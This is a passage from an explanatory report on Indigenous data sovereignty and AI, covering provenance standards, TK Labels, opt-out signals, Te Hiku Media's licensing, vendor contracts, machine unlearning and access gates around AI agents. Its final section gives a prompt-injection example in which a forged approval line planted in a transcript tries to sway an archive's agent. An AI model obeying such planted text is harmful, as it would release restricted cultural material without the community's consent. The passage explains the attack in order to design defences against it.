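A provenance record covers where data came from, whom it concerns and how people have used it. In 2025 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, issued the first international standard for what such a record should contain for Indigenous data, IEEE 2890-2025.

The project took more than five years, from authorisation on 3 June 2020 to approval on 10 September 2025 and publication on 14 November 2025 (IEEE, 2025). Stephanie Russo Carroll, lead author of the 2021 paper on CARE and FAIR, chaired the working group, which had an Indigenous caucus. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA) hosted consultation webinars in April and June 2023. According to its *IEEE Provenance*, GIDA checked that people giving feedback were Indigenous or had authority to represent an Indigenous community. A 24-page draft followed in November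 2024.

The standard covers historical collections as well as new data. IEEE summarises its scope as:

- the core parameters of a provenance record, and how to embed them digitally
- when, where, how and in what format to disclose provenance
- links between data and people and place, so that later users can still identify it as Indigenous data
- support for sharing benefits with the people concerned, where appropriate
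- fields that different databases can exchange
- any limits on recognising provenance.

In the Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process* (2025), Carroll explains that provenance should show where data originated, how it has moved and how it may have changed. A provenance record for the Havasupai blood samples would have listed each laboratory that received them and what that laboratory studied.

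The standard also counts devices, applications and systems that handle data as "data actors", along with people and organisations, but people remain responsible for what the machines do. So if an AI agent merges two tables and drops the provenance fields, the organisation running the agent has failed to keep the record.

IEEE 2890 is a "recommended practice", a type of IEEE document that uses "should" rather than "shall", so its steps are not mandatory. Adoption is voluntary, and nobody is obliged to check whether a company that says it will follow the standard does so. A funder, publisher or government could make the recommendations mandatory by writing them into a grant, policy or law. Carroll expects this and describes the standard as "scaffolding" for later policies.

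Even full compliance would not guarantee that the data was released with permission. A company could accurately document that a dataset came from a hapū that never agreed to its release. The record would make the breach easier to prove, but it would not prevent it.

Many databases also have no field for this information. *How can biological databases support the new UN mechanism for benefit-sharing* reports a 2023 spot check of 43 biological databases. Of the 18 that held non-human data collected from the wild, only five had a visible field for the place of collection. A database without that field is unlikely to have one for the people whose land the data came from.

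### Can software act on a Label?

Suppose the university that holds the hapū's 62 interviews gives the collection a DOI, a permanent identifier, and the hapū applies a TK Non-Commercial Label. DataCite, which registers DOIs for research data, has metadata fields that hold an identifier for the type of Label (TK Attribution is "TK-A"), a link to the project in the Hub, and the Label as free text. An AI agent looking up the DOI can retrieve all of this.

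Whether the agent can act on it depends on more than the file format. *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression* (Vaughan, 2026) divides "machine readable" into five properties. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft has no official standing and expires in January 2027, but its tests are more precise than most. The table applies them to the hapū's Label and to TDMRep, a protocol that lets a rights holder set a value to 1 to reserve content from text and data mining, or 0 to allow it.

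| Property | Test | The hapū's Label in a DataCite record | A TDMRep reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discoverable | Can an agent find the statement from the item's identifier, by a general method? | Yes from the DOI, no from a loose copy | Yes, at a fixed address on the website |
| Parseable | Does a schema or grammar determine whether the statement is valid? | Yes for the fields, but the hapū's own text is just a string | Yes |
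| Interpretable | Does every term resolve to a shared, published definition? | Yes for the type of Label, no for the hapū's own conditions | Yes |
| Actionable | Does it settle the agent's next action without a person? | Sometimes | Yes, if the action is mining |
| Verifiable | Can the agent confirm that an authorised party made the statement and nobody altered it? | Partly, by following the link to the Hub | Weakly, because only someone who controls the site can put the file there |

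The Label works best when the request is plainly commercial. If a games company's agent asks to train a voice model, the answer is clearly no. In a mixed case, such as a paid language class, the agent has to read the hapū's own text or ask the hapū. TK Attribution is harder still to apply to training, because a developer cannot easily credit a named elder whenever a model draws on her words.

Vaughan rules out using a language model to read the free text. A model may be confidently wrong about what the text permits, and a person would have to read the text to check, which is the work the model was supposed to replace. Somebody could also write a text that misleads the model into a permissive answer. Vaughan works for the Common Crawl Foundation, which copies large parts of the web, and some of his argument concerns the cost of reading billions of pages. An agent working with 62 interviews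 does not face that cost. It could still misread the text, but the harm depends on whether the error wrongly permits or wrongly blocks a release. A developer could let the model's reading trigger a refusal or a referral, but never authorise a release. A mistaken reading would then usually waste some of the hapū's and the user's time.

C2PA, an industry specification for attaching a signed record to a file, is the best answer so far to the verification problem. Software can use the signature to detect whether anyone has changed the file or the record. The signature shows who signed, but not whether that person had the authority to make statements about the material. A university employee could validly sign a false statement that the hapū had agreed to commercial use. To catch this, the agent would need to check the signer against a list of people with that authority, maintained by the hapū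 itself.

Vaughan warns developers against ignoring a statement because it lacks one of the five properties, since no mechanism now in use has all five. An example would be disregarding TK Labels until they carry signatures.

### Opting out of AI training

Developers are already building software that obeys machine-readable refusals, mainly because of European copyright law. A 2019 EU directive allows text and data mining of online works unless the rights holder has reserved the right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". Research organisations mining for scientific purposes have a separate exception, which applies even when the rights holder has made a reservation.

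A German appeal court in Hamburg interpreted the phrase in December 2025. The photographer Robert Kneschke had sued LAION, a non-profit that built a large dataset of images and captions used in AI training. The platform that displayed his pictures had reserved rights in ordinary prose in its terms and conditions. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) reports that the court required software to be able to capture the text of a reservation and interpret it well enough to exclude the protected content automatically. The platform's terms did not meet this requirement, and LAION won under both exceptions.

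The court judged the terms by the technology of late 2021, when LAION made its copies and language models that extract meaning from ordinary text were not yet widely available. Open Future doubts that a court would decide the same way about copying done in 2025. Other courts have disagreed about the standard. An Amsterdam court held in 2024 that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process a reservation, while a Danish court accepted a prohibition in a web page's data policy in October 2025. A European court might therefore treat the prose of a TK Label as machine-readable, even though it fails Vaughan's tests.

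That would not help most communities, because only the rights holder can make the reservation. For the hapū's interviews, the rights holder may be the interviewer or the university. If the copyright has expired, nobody can make the reservation.

The technical standards are unsettled too. In January 2026, *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller, 2026) described an IETF working group that had missed its August 2025 target for a common vocabulary, which Keller co-edits. Publishers wanted to stay in search results while refusing AI summaries, but AI developers that run search engines replied that the two were no longer separable. The chairs cut the draft to two categories, roughly model training and traditional search, without consensus on either. A new draft followed in April, and the work was still unfinished in July. A rival draft, IETF's *A Vocabulary for Controlling Usage of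 Content*, was renewed unchanged in March only to keep it from expiring.

The internet company Cloudflare introduced its own three signals (search, AI input and AI training), and a group supported mainly by US publishers released a licensing protocol that incorporates them. The registry Spawning, where creators could list work they did not want used for training, has closed. The EU's voluntary code for AI developers is probably the commitment that matters most in practice. Its signatories promise that their crawlers will obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages crawlers may not fetch.

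All these vocabularies sort uses into kinds, such as training or search, and have no term for a storytelling season or a clan. A community that runs its own website still has the crude option of using robots.txt to refuse all crawling, but if its material is on a university's site, the university controls that file.

### How Labels get lost

Labels can be lost before data leaves the archive. Mukurtu's *Using Labels and Notices* warns that a Label applied to a collection affects only the collection's own page, not the items in it. Someone who reaches a single song through a search engine may never see the Label.

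Downloading a file separates it from its catalogue entry, which is often the only place the Label appears. Scrapers extract the main text of a web page and typically discard icons, sidebars and metadata. Software that prepares documents for an AI agent may cut them into short passages, separating a Label on the first page from a passage on page nine. Summaries also lose the Label unless the software adds it back.

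Participants at *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* with American Indian and Alaska Native people urged better tracking of data because they expected it to become "increasingly disconnected from any people or group" as researchers shared and reused it.

Small losses of Labels compound each time data is copied. If 80 per cent of Labels survive each copying, about 41 per cent remain after four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). To keep 90 per cent through four copyings, each one would have to preserve about 97.4 per cent. Actual losses vary more from one copying to the next, since a single scraper that stores only plain text can remove every Label at once.

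The losses also make a missing Label weaker evidence that a file is open. Suppose a community has labelled the 100 recordings it restricts in an archive of 1,000. At first, every unlabelled recording is open. After the four rounds of copying, 41 restricted recordings still have their Labels and 59 do not, so 59 of the 959 unlabelled recordings, or about 6 per cent, are restricted. If a wrongful release is 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, this is about three times the 2 per cent threshold for withholding. A rule of "no Label, no restriction" would therefore be reasonable inside the archive but wrong for the copies.

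Vaughan points out that an agent looking at a copy can't tell whether a statement was removed or never existed, unless the statement was bound to the content in a way that reveals tampering. C2PA does this for files, but anyone can still retype or paste the words into a new document. For the hapū's interviews, the most useful precaution may be to put the DOI or Hub link on every page of every transcript, since a line of text survives most scraping. The agent could then look up the current Label instead of relying on an old copy.

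### Finding Indigenous knowledge in unlabelled papers

Most existing research papers never had a Label. According to Native News Online's *Indigenous Scholars Establish Guidelines for Governance of Indigenous Data in Scholarly Publishing* (2026), future papers may improve with guidelines that a team of Indigenous scholars led by Lydia Jennings wrote for researchers and publishers. In older papers, software would have to recognise Indigenous knowledge from the text itself.

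In *IKTRACE*, Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) tried this on 417 public documents about the Canadian Arctic, totaling about 31,000 pages and dating from 1990 to 2023. They began with a taxonomy of nine domains, such as food systems, governance and health. The taxonomy grew out of a January 2024 workshop on muskoxen in Cambridge Bay, Nunavut, where Inuit participants defined terms in their own frame of reference. Researchers and community members revised it until December 2025.

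The team then used three methods to search the documents:

| Method | What it does | Output | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition | Finds names of communities, knowledge holders, organisations and places | Over 100,000 entities | One expert checked 20% and accepted 94.87% of them |
| Semantic similarity | Compares each sentence with the average meaning of a set of seed terms | Over 6,500 matches | Three experts checked 105: 65% were in the right category and 78% were useful to communities |
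| Extraction by a language model | Fills in ten fields, such as traditional territory and Inuit law | Over 64,000 instances | No score; a preliminary inspection found invented or misattributed relationships |

The 94.87 per cent score is for the easier task. Recognising "Inuit Circumpolar Council" as an organisation is much simpler than recognising that a sentence about sea ice rests on an elder's knowledge. The similarity search comes closer to the harder task, but it put about a third of the 105 sampled passages in the wrong category. With so small a sample, the true rate of correct categorisation could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 75 per cent. The scores also measure only how much of what the software found was right, not how much it missed, so a document with no matches may still contain Indigenous knowledge.

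The reviewers were researchers who work closely with Indigenous communities. Review by community members is planned for the next phase. The software also removed figures and acknowledgments before searching, as is normal practice, but a paper might well display a Label or credit a community there.

Detection creates a risk because a tool that finds passages about traditional medicine for a community to review can find the same passages for a drug company. Azin and colleagues describe their work as identification rather than extraction, and they used only public documents, leaving out sacred and undocumented knowledge. But they put datasets and implementation details in a public repository, and one of their methods relies on an outside company's extraction service. Under the OCAP principle of possession, a community would want to hold the results itself.

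The tool creates risk by collecting thousands of scattered passages and sorting them by topic, place and people, which turns a large search into a short one. The results are therefore more sensitive than the papers they came from, and the community should receive them before anyone else does. The tool adds little risk for a single paper, which anyone could already read, and a company with a good language model could build a similar tool.

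An AI developer could use such a detector more safely by limiting what it reports. When it finds a likely passage, it could attach something like a TK Notice and pause the use until someone has contacted the community, without copying the passage into an index. Getting a third of the categories wrong would matter less, because the community could still review a misfiled passage. The detector should not write Labels itself, because a Label records a community's decision, which a program cannot determine by finding an elder's words.

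## Licences, contracts and community-held infrastructure

A Label states a community's conditions, but enforcing them requires a legal agreement or control of the machines that hold the data. Te Hiku Media, the Māori radio station in dispute with OpenAI, has worked on both for more than a decade.

### How Te Hiku Media built a speech recogniser

Te Hiku dates from December 1990, is based in Kaitāia in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs collectively to five iwi. Its programmes included interviews with native-speaking elders, and it kept the recordings. Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) reports that 84 per cent of these iwi's members live outside the region, so most could hear the archive only if it went online.

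In 2014 Te Hiku opened its own website for the recordings. It distrusted the large platforms for two reasons. Google's terms gave the company the right to make derivative works from uploaded material, which Te Hiku thought could include training AI. Facebook could also cut off a live stream for playing copyrighted music, even if the station had a licence to stream it. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) advises other communities to start a radio station but not to store their data on "free" platforms.

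Staff could not transcribe thousands of hours of audio by hand, so in 2018 Te Hiku obtained government funding to teach computers te reo Māori, the Māori language. It asked the public to read phrases aloud, and told contributors that they would still own the audio and that Te Hiku would look after it. In ten days, about 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of audio, according to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) gives the campaign's total as nearly 400 hours, which probably includes recordings made after the first ten days.

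Te Hiku's first speech recogniser used an open-source design from Mozilla. Te Hiku later trained a bilingual model from scratch on its own data, because many speakers switch between Māori and English. That model has 120 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the largest versions of OpenAI's Whisper have 1,550 million.

To measure progress, the team built a test called Te Taumata from 37 speakers in its archive. The team cares most about the part that uses four native speakers born before 1930, who grew up with little English at home. On Te Taumata, the recogniser's word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong, fell from 27 to 10 per cent. As the model improved on the oldest speakers, it became slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on bilingual speech. Te Hiku accepted this because its priority was its elders' way of speaking, whereas a company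 that wanted the most users would probably have chosen differently.

The model also got worse on FLEURS, a public benchmark that covers about a hundred languages. Duncan and colleagues found only four Māori speakers in FLEURS, two of them with poor pronunciation, reading sentences translated from Wikipedia. Their criticism of FLEURS is convincing, but Te Hiku built its own test from its own archive and has not released it, so outsiders cannot check the 10 per cent figure. The figure therefore measures how well the model handles the speech Te Hiku cares about, mostly from the far north.

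*Māori text-to-speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) reported in May 2026 that the recogniser was 92 per cent accurate for te reo Māori and 82 per cent accurate for bilingual speech. Cleary's *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (2024) had already reported the 92 per cent figure in December 2024, so it is not evidence of progress since then. Te Hiku also offers a transcription service, Kaituhi, and a pronunciation app, Rongo.

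The work has been expensive. Mahelona mentioned $15 million in funding in 2022 slides, without specifying the currency. Much of the later research depended on a government grant to the station's Papa Reo project. RNZ describes the grant as lasting seven years from 2020, so it is close to its end.

### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku is the kaitiaki of the recordings and does not regard itself as their owner. It wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence to reflect that. Under the licence, tikanga governs both the data and any tools made from it. Use must respect the mana (authority and standing) of the people the data came from, and any benefit must go back to them. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that the licence forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. The licence also covers partnerships with outside agencies, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

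Some versions of the licence cover particular products. Te Hiku Media's licence for Kaituhi bars customers from using the service to build Māori datasets or language models. Without that clause, a company could feed Kaituhi thousands of hours of scraped audio and use the transcripts to train a competitor. An iwi that uploads its own recordings remains their kaitiaki and decides whether Te Hiku may use them to improve the service.

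Te Hiku refused an open-source licence because most Māori lack the money and computing power to profit from open data, while large companies have both. In its own licence, Te Hiku argues that by "simply open sourcing our data and knowledge", Māori would allow themselves to be colonised again, digitally.

Te Hiku has itself relied on open software from Mozilla and NVIDIA, and on public money. One could argue that a small radio station could never have built a speech recogniser if everyone restricted their work as Te Hiku does. This is a fair point about the tools, and Te Hiku might do more good by sharing some of its code. It is a much weaker argument for releasing the recordings. Mozilla chose to give its software away, whereas 2,500 people read phrases aloud on the understanding that Te Hiku would guard the recordings. Releasing the audio would break that promise, regardless of who paid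 for the servers.

Te Hiku calls the text a "living license" and changes it as it sees fit. That suits tikanga, but a user who accepted the 2021 wording may not be bound by a clause added in 2026. Te Hiku could reduce the uncertainty by dating each version and asking users to accept changes.

A New Zealand government lab also uses the licence by default for cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* explains that the lab puts the licence wording inside the image, report or video itself, so that people who copy the file also copy the conditions. This is a sensible precaution because Labels are easily lost.

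### Whisper, and people who never signed

OpenAI trained Whisper, released in September 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran (2023) reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori. That is about 0.2 per cent of the total, but more than three times what Te Hiku had collected from volunteers.

Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected to Whisper on behalf of Papa Reo in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. As Willison (2023) quotes them, they asked where the developers got their Indigenous data, who gave them access, and who gave them the right to build something from it and release it openly. OpenAI did not respond when Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, asked for comment.

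The 1,381 hours may overstate the amount of Māori speech. OpenAI used software to identify the language of each recording, and its paper on Whisper reports that most of the supposedly Welsh audio in its translation data was English. OpenAI has not released the dataset, so outsiders can't check whether other audio was mislabelled as Māori or whether any of the recordings came from Te Hiku. The complaint about consent does not depend on the number of hours, but a lawsuit over particular recordings would need to identify them.

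Even with that evidence, the Kaitiakitanga licence might not help Te Hiku. A licence is a permission with conditions, and someone who never accepted it has not agreed to the conditions. Te Hiku would then have to rely on copyright. The table shows how Te Hiku's position depends on what a company did.

| What the company did | Can Te Hiku rely on the agreement? | Can it rely on copyright? |
|---|---|---|
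| Accepted the licence, then used the audio for surveillance | Yes | Possibly, if the company copied more than the licence allowed |
| Got the audio from a licensee who broke the terms | Only against the licensee | Possibly, against both |
| Scraped the audio without accepting anything | Probably not | Possibly, unless an exception covers the copying |
| Trained on other people's recordings of te reo Māori | No | No |

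Usually only the copyright holder or someone with an exclusive licence can sue for infringement, so Te Hiku's promise that contributors keep ownership might mean that it needs their authority to go to court. Copyright also protects a recording but not the language in it, so no Te Hiku licence could stop a company from learning te reo Māori from someone else's videos.

A prohibition posted on a website has similar limits. The Blackfoot dictionary's *Copyright* page allows people to use the material for teaching and learning, but expressly forbids data mining and scraping. A careful developer would comply, but the First Peoples' Cultural Council (2026), which supports Indigenous languages in British Columbia, describes a "smash-and-grab" approach in which AI developers disregard terms of use. Like a Label, such a notice may still be useful as evidence in court.

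### Contracts with vendors

Communities have more power over companies that want their business. A signed contract binds the company whether or not the community owns a copyright. Under the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma's *ILDA User Agreement*, for example, the tribe decides who may use a software tool for working with archival language material, and each user must sign the agreement. Te Kāhui Raraunga's *Terms of use* similarly bind each iwi information manager who accepts them. These agreements bind fewer people than a public licence but are much easier to enforce.

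When a tribe buys cloud storage or an AI service, the vendor usually supplies the contract. A tribal data addendum is a document attached to that contract that sets the tribe's own terms and takes priority where the two conflict. The Open Sovereignty Lab, a US project that advises tribes on AI and cloud computing, lists such addendums among its resources, along with rules for certifying vendors. An addendum for an AI service might include these clauses:

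| Clause | What it stops | What it costs the tribe |
|---|---|---|
| No training on tribal data, including prompts and logs | The vendor building its next model from the tribe's records | Possibly a higher price, since some vendors discount in return for data |
| The same terms for every subcontractor | A transfer to a company that has promised nothing | Fewer vendors to choose from |
| Export on request, in an open format | Lock-in when the tribe wants to leave | Staff time to test that the export works |
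| Deletion at the end, with written proof | The vendor keeping old copies | An auditor, if the tribe wants more than the vendor's word |
| Limited waiver of immunity | Open-ended lawsuits against the tribe | A harder negotiation |

The export clause makes the data portable, so the tribe can move it to another vendor and carry on working. An Indigenous institution in Canada lacked this protection when a web design company offered to improve the look of its database of oral stories. The employee who signed the contract did not know how carefully other people had organised the material behind the site. The company scraped the public pages, rebuilt the database with many errors, and put it on a commercial server whose exact terms nobody knew. A linguist who had worked on the original thought a tenth of the fee would have paid for a proper update.

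An AI service makes portability harder, because the useful part may be a model that the vendor adapted to the tribe's language. The tribe can demand the files that contain the adaptation, but they generally work only with the base model they were made for. If that base model is secret, the tribe can take away its recordings and corrections but not a working system. Adapting a model that anyone can download is therefore safer.

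Tribes in the United States have sovereign immunity, so nobody can sue them unless they or Congress agree. Vendors often want a waiver in case the tribe does not pay. A tribe can also waive its immunity without noticing. In *C & L Enterprises v. Citizen Band Potawatomi* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a tribe had waived its immunity by signing a roofing contract with an arbitration clause, although the contract never mentioned immunity. Arbitration clauses are common in software terms, so an addendum should replace them with a narrower waiver. The tribe might allow claims for unpaid fees up to the value of the contract, in one named court, with no power to seize data or encryption keys.

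Open Sovereignty Lab's *Digital Self-Determination and Legal Foundations* argues that tribal law should govern how AI uses tribal information, because no federal or state law deals specifically with AI and Indigenous communities. It cites *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), in which the Supreme Court held that the Muscogee reservation still exists because Congress never clearly ended it. That was a criminal case about land, so it is a weak basis for regulating a server in another state. *Montana v. United States* (1981) is more useful because, although it generally limits a tribe's power over non-members, it makes an exception for those who enter contracts or other consensual dealings with the tribe. A vendor that signs an addendum naming tribal law and a tribal court will find it much harder to deny that they apply.

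Enforcing a contract still depends on someone noticing a breach and paying lawyers. *AI for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, from the First Peoples' Cultural Council, comes with ten questions for communities to ask technology companies before sharing language resources. Asking them is a cheaper first step, and a company that cannot answer them is unlikely to keep a complicated contract.

### Holding the keys and the machines

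Possession, the last of the OCAP principles, reduces the need to trust a vendor. A community can possess its data without owning a data centre. Open Sovereignty Lab's *About the Playbook* describes how tribes that use the large commercial clouds can hold their encryption keys outside the cloud.

In a typical system of this kind, the cloud company stores only encrypted data. Each file has its own key, and a master key on a machine the tribe controls encrypts those keys. When a program needs a file, the cloud sends the file's encrypted key to the tribe's machine, which either decrypts it or refuses, and logs the request. If the tribe shuts the machine down, nobody can open the stored files, including the cloud company. A court order served on the company would then produce only encrypted data, which partly addresses the concern about American companies storing Māori records.

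However, most programs have to decrypt data before they can search it or feed it to a model. The data is then readable on the cloud company's machines, and a program may copy it. A tribe that later withdraws a key can't recall those copies, so the Lab's claim that tribes can revoke access "instantly" is true only of the stored files.

The playbook is an initiative of 580 Strategies, and the Open Sovereignty Lab says it consulted tribes and drew on real implementations. In mid-2026 the Lab still described its resources as under active development, with a full release due that year. A tribe considering the playbook should ask to see a working example first.

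A community can also run the AI model on its own computers, so that no data has to leave them. Speech recognisers are small enough for this. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of Te Hiku's takes up about 240 megabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. Language models are much larger, but by November 2026 Willison was running one with 27 billion parameters on his laptop. At half a byte per parameter, that model would take up 13.5 gigabytes. Communities cannot run the strongest models themselves, because the makers do not release them.

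In July 2026, graduates of a seven-week training programme for Indigenous people showed locally run tools at Mila, an AI institute in Montréal. *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (McLauchlan, 2026) describes three of them. SAI Cheese is a dental care app that stores health data locally. Portage helps schoolteachers and draws on cultural knowledge, and its first layer deals with data governance. Landlens uses public data to estimate the combined effect of many land developments. These were pitches, so they show what a small team can design in a few weeks, but not whether a clinic could depend on such a tool for years.

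At the same event, the geneticist Krystal Tsosie argued that communities should keep samples and data on their ancestral lands. She co-founded the Native BioData Consortium, which runs a biobank on the Cheyenne River Sioux reservation in South Dakota. If the Havasupai blood had been stored in a biobank like this, researchers elsewhere would have had to ask an Indigenous institution for it. In New Zealand, Te Kāhui Raraunga has designed Te Pā Tūwatawata, named after a fortified village, as a network of data storage sites under iwi control.

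| Form of possession | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keys outside the cloud | The cloud company opening stored files without the tribe's approval | A key machine that must never fail; if the tribe loses the keys, it loses the data |
| Local model | Prompts and files going to an outside AI company | Hardware, repairs, security updates, and usually a weaker model |
| Community biobank | A university passing samples on without asking | Freezers, backup power, laboratory staff and secure buildings |
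| Storage network run by iwi | One company or ministry controlling every copy | Several sites to staff and protect, which small iwi may have to share |

None of these protects against a staff member who copies files or a council that makes a bad decision. The company that built a local model may also have trained it on scraped Indigenous data. Running that model locally keeps the community's new data safe but does not resolve the grievance over the scraping.

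Running costs can undermine possession even when the technology works. Te Taka Keegan's team at the University of Waikato built a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from about 2,200 sentences read by one expert speaker. In *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026), Keegan said that the richness of the language lies in its dialects, which a single standard voice would miss. The Waikato Herald described the voice as nearing public release, but by May 2026 Keegan had decided not to release the model publicly while he consulted the three iwi to which the speaker belongs, because he thought they should be its guardians, not the university. A Wellington company, Catalyst IT, donated the hosting and computing power, but only for a year. Unless somebody pays for them after that, the voice could become unusable even if the iwi gain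 authority over it.

### Getting data back out of a model

The Algonquian Dictionaries and Language Resources project supports a dozen dictionaries of related Indigenous languages, mostly in Canada. In March 2023 two students asked its editors for the full database, saying that their thesis director was planning a machine translation system for one of the languages. The editors replied that this required the language group's permission, which the director had already failed to get. The team mined all the dictionary's trilingual example sentences anyway and trained models on them.

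In October 2023 the team presented the work at a conference and claimed to have collaborated with the Indigenous group. One of the dictionary's editors was in the audience. The Indigenous organisations and the editors then sent a joint letter demanding that the team delete the data from every repository, corpus and backup, and stop using the word "collaboration". Azin and colleagues cite the demand as an example of the CARE principles in practice.

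The case also affected other researchers. A group of European linguists had asked politely for similar data and drafted a restrictive agreement that respected OCAP. The Indigenous group refused them because of what the first team had done, and the linguists accepted the refusal. The project then posted a ban on data mining. The first version banned mining "without permission", but the project dropped those words because it did not have enough staff to handle requests. A community may therefore refuse everyone because it lacks the staff to consider each request.

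The letter asked for the data back but did not mention the trained models. Deleting stored data can be tedious, but it is possible because each copy is a file that someone can find and erase. If every copy is encrypted with the same key, destroying the key makes the backups unreadable too. In training a model, however, each sentence slightly adjusts millions of parameters that other sentences also adjust, so no group of parameters contains the dictionary.

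In *Māori language governance & removal*, a request on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed retraining OpenAI's transcription model Whisper without te reo Māori. A respondent answered that only OpenAI had the training data to do this, and suggested a workaround. Whisper chooses a language before it transcribes, and a developer can set the probability of choosing Māori to zero. This blocks Māori transcripts in that developer's product but doesn't change the model's parameters, and anyone who downloads Whisper can leave the setting out.

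The reliable method is to retrain without the withdrawn data. This is very expensive for a large model, but a developer can plan for it. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their answers. To remove a recording, the developer retrains only the model that used it. Suppose there are 20 parts and the hapū from earlier sections withdraws its 62 interviews. If all 62 are in one part, the developer redoes about a twentieth of the work. If they are scattered at random, about 19 of the 20 parts will contain at least one (20 × (1 − 0.95⁶²) ≈ 19.2), and the developer has to retrain almost every model. Developers should therefore group data by authority holder from the start. Splitting the data does tend to make each model less accurate, because it learns from less.

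Most research on machine unlearning looks for methods that take less computation than retraining from scratch, such as further training that makes a finished model worse at recalling particular material. These methods can appear to work until someone tests them harder. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) gave a simulated attacker some of the facts that a model was supposed to have lost. After training on those facts, the model regained 88 per cent of its original accuracy on other supposedly removed facts that the attacker had not supplied, so the information had evidently remained in the model.

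Even without an attacker, a model can regain knowledge it was meant to forget when developers round its parameters, which they often do to fit it on a smaller computer. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models kept an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83 per cent after heavy rounding. Both experiments used text models, so the numbers may not carry over to speech, and newer methods may do better. But a community should not accept a company's claim that a model has forgotten its data if the only evidence is that the model no longer repeats it.

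A regulator or a contract can require a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. An addendum could include the same remedy for a model trained in breach of its terms. The threat of deletion might deter a company more than a damages claim would, since retraining can cost far more than the data was worth. Deletion works only while the company controls every copy. OpenAI published Whisper's parameters for anyone to download, so even if it deleted its own copies, others would remain.

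The most important decision is therefore whether to release a model's parameters at all. If people use a model through a service the community runs, the community can switch it off, as the three Waikato iwi could with their voice model. The community can also keep sensitive material, such as the hapū's interviews, out of training and let an AI system look it up when needed. The hapū could then withdraw an interview by deleting its file, provided the system had not already passed a copy to someone else.

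## Rules inside an AI agent, and gates around it

If a community keeps sensitive material out of training but lets an AI system look it up, its rules have to work for every request. In the invented example of the winter story archive, the man adopted by a clan visits the archive's website in January and asks its AI agent to find a story his adoptive grandmother recorded and write a short version for his children. His name is not on the clan's membership list, so the archive's rules neither allow nor forbid the request.

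| Step | What the software checks | What can go wrong without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The man's login and his stated purpose | The agent describes him as a clan member because he typed that he was |
| Search | Which catalogue entries he may see | The search results quote the story before anyone has allowed access |
| Access gate | Season, clan and purpose, against the current policy | The model decides for itself whether to open the file |
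| Referral | The committee's address, and the signature on its reply | The agent asks the wrong body, or accepts a forged approval |
| Answer | Where the short version may go, and for how long | It stays in the agent's memory and reappears in July |
| Log | That the gate, not the model, recorded each decision | The committee cannot tell who received what |

The search step is easy to overlook, but it can reveal what a recording says without the agent opening the file. An archive makes recordings searchable by content by indexing their transcripts, and search results usually show a few lines around each match, so twenty searches could reveal most of a short story. The archive's search should therefore return only a title, or nothing if the title is itself sensitive.

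No rule covers the request, so the gate keeps the file closed and sends the culture committee the man's name, the story's title and his purpose. A committee member who knows the family approves access to this one story until the season closes. The approval carries the committee's digital signature and goes straight to the gate, bypassing the agent, because a model can treat text in a document as an instruction. Attackers exploit this weakness through "prompt injection". For example, someone could add a line to a transcript stating that the committee has approved all requests, which might affect the model's output but would not open the gate.

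Once the gate releases the transcript, the story is in the model's input and the gate can't remove it. The software around the model should then stop the agent from sending anything to outside services, such as a translation website, for the rest of the task. The father can still copy the short version by hand, so the tribe has to rely on him, as it would if he had heard the story in person.

The log needs protection too, because a list of who asked for which story reveals family ties. The committee should decide who can read the log and how long the archive keeps it.

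### What a gate leaves to the model

A gate protects only the files behind it. Suppose that in July the agent searches the web and finds a story that should be told only in winter, posted years ago by a collector. The archive's gate doesn't cover the web, so only the model's training and written instructions can stop the agent from summarising the story. The model can also do things that a gate can't, such as asking a user how they are related to a clan, or explaining a refusal without embarrassing them.

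Behaviour trained into a model is present in every product that uses the model, including those whose developers have never heard of the tribe, while written instructions apply only where a developer has included them. Neither guarantees compliance, so how much a community should rely on them depends on how often agents follow the rules they are given.

### How reliably agents follow written policies

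Researchers often measure this with τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs. The agent receives a company's policy in ordinary prose and has software tools for looking up and changing records. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some tasks require the agent to refuse a request and others require it to make the correct change. An agent that refused everything would therefore score badly. That scoring suits Indigenous data, where wrongful refusals also do harm.

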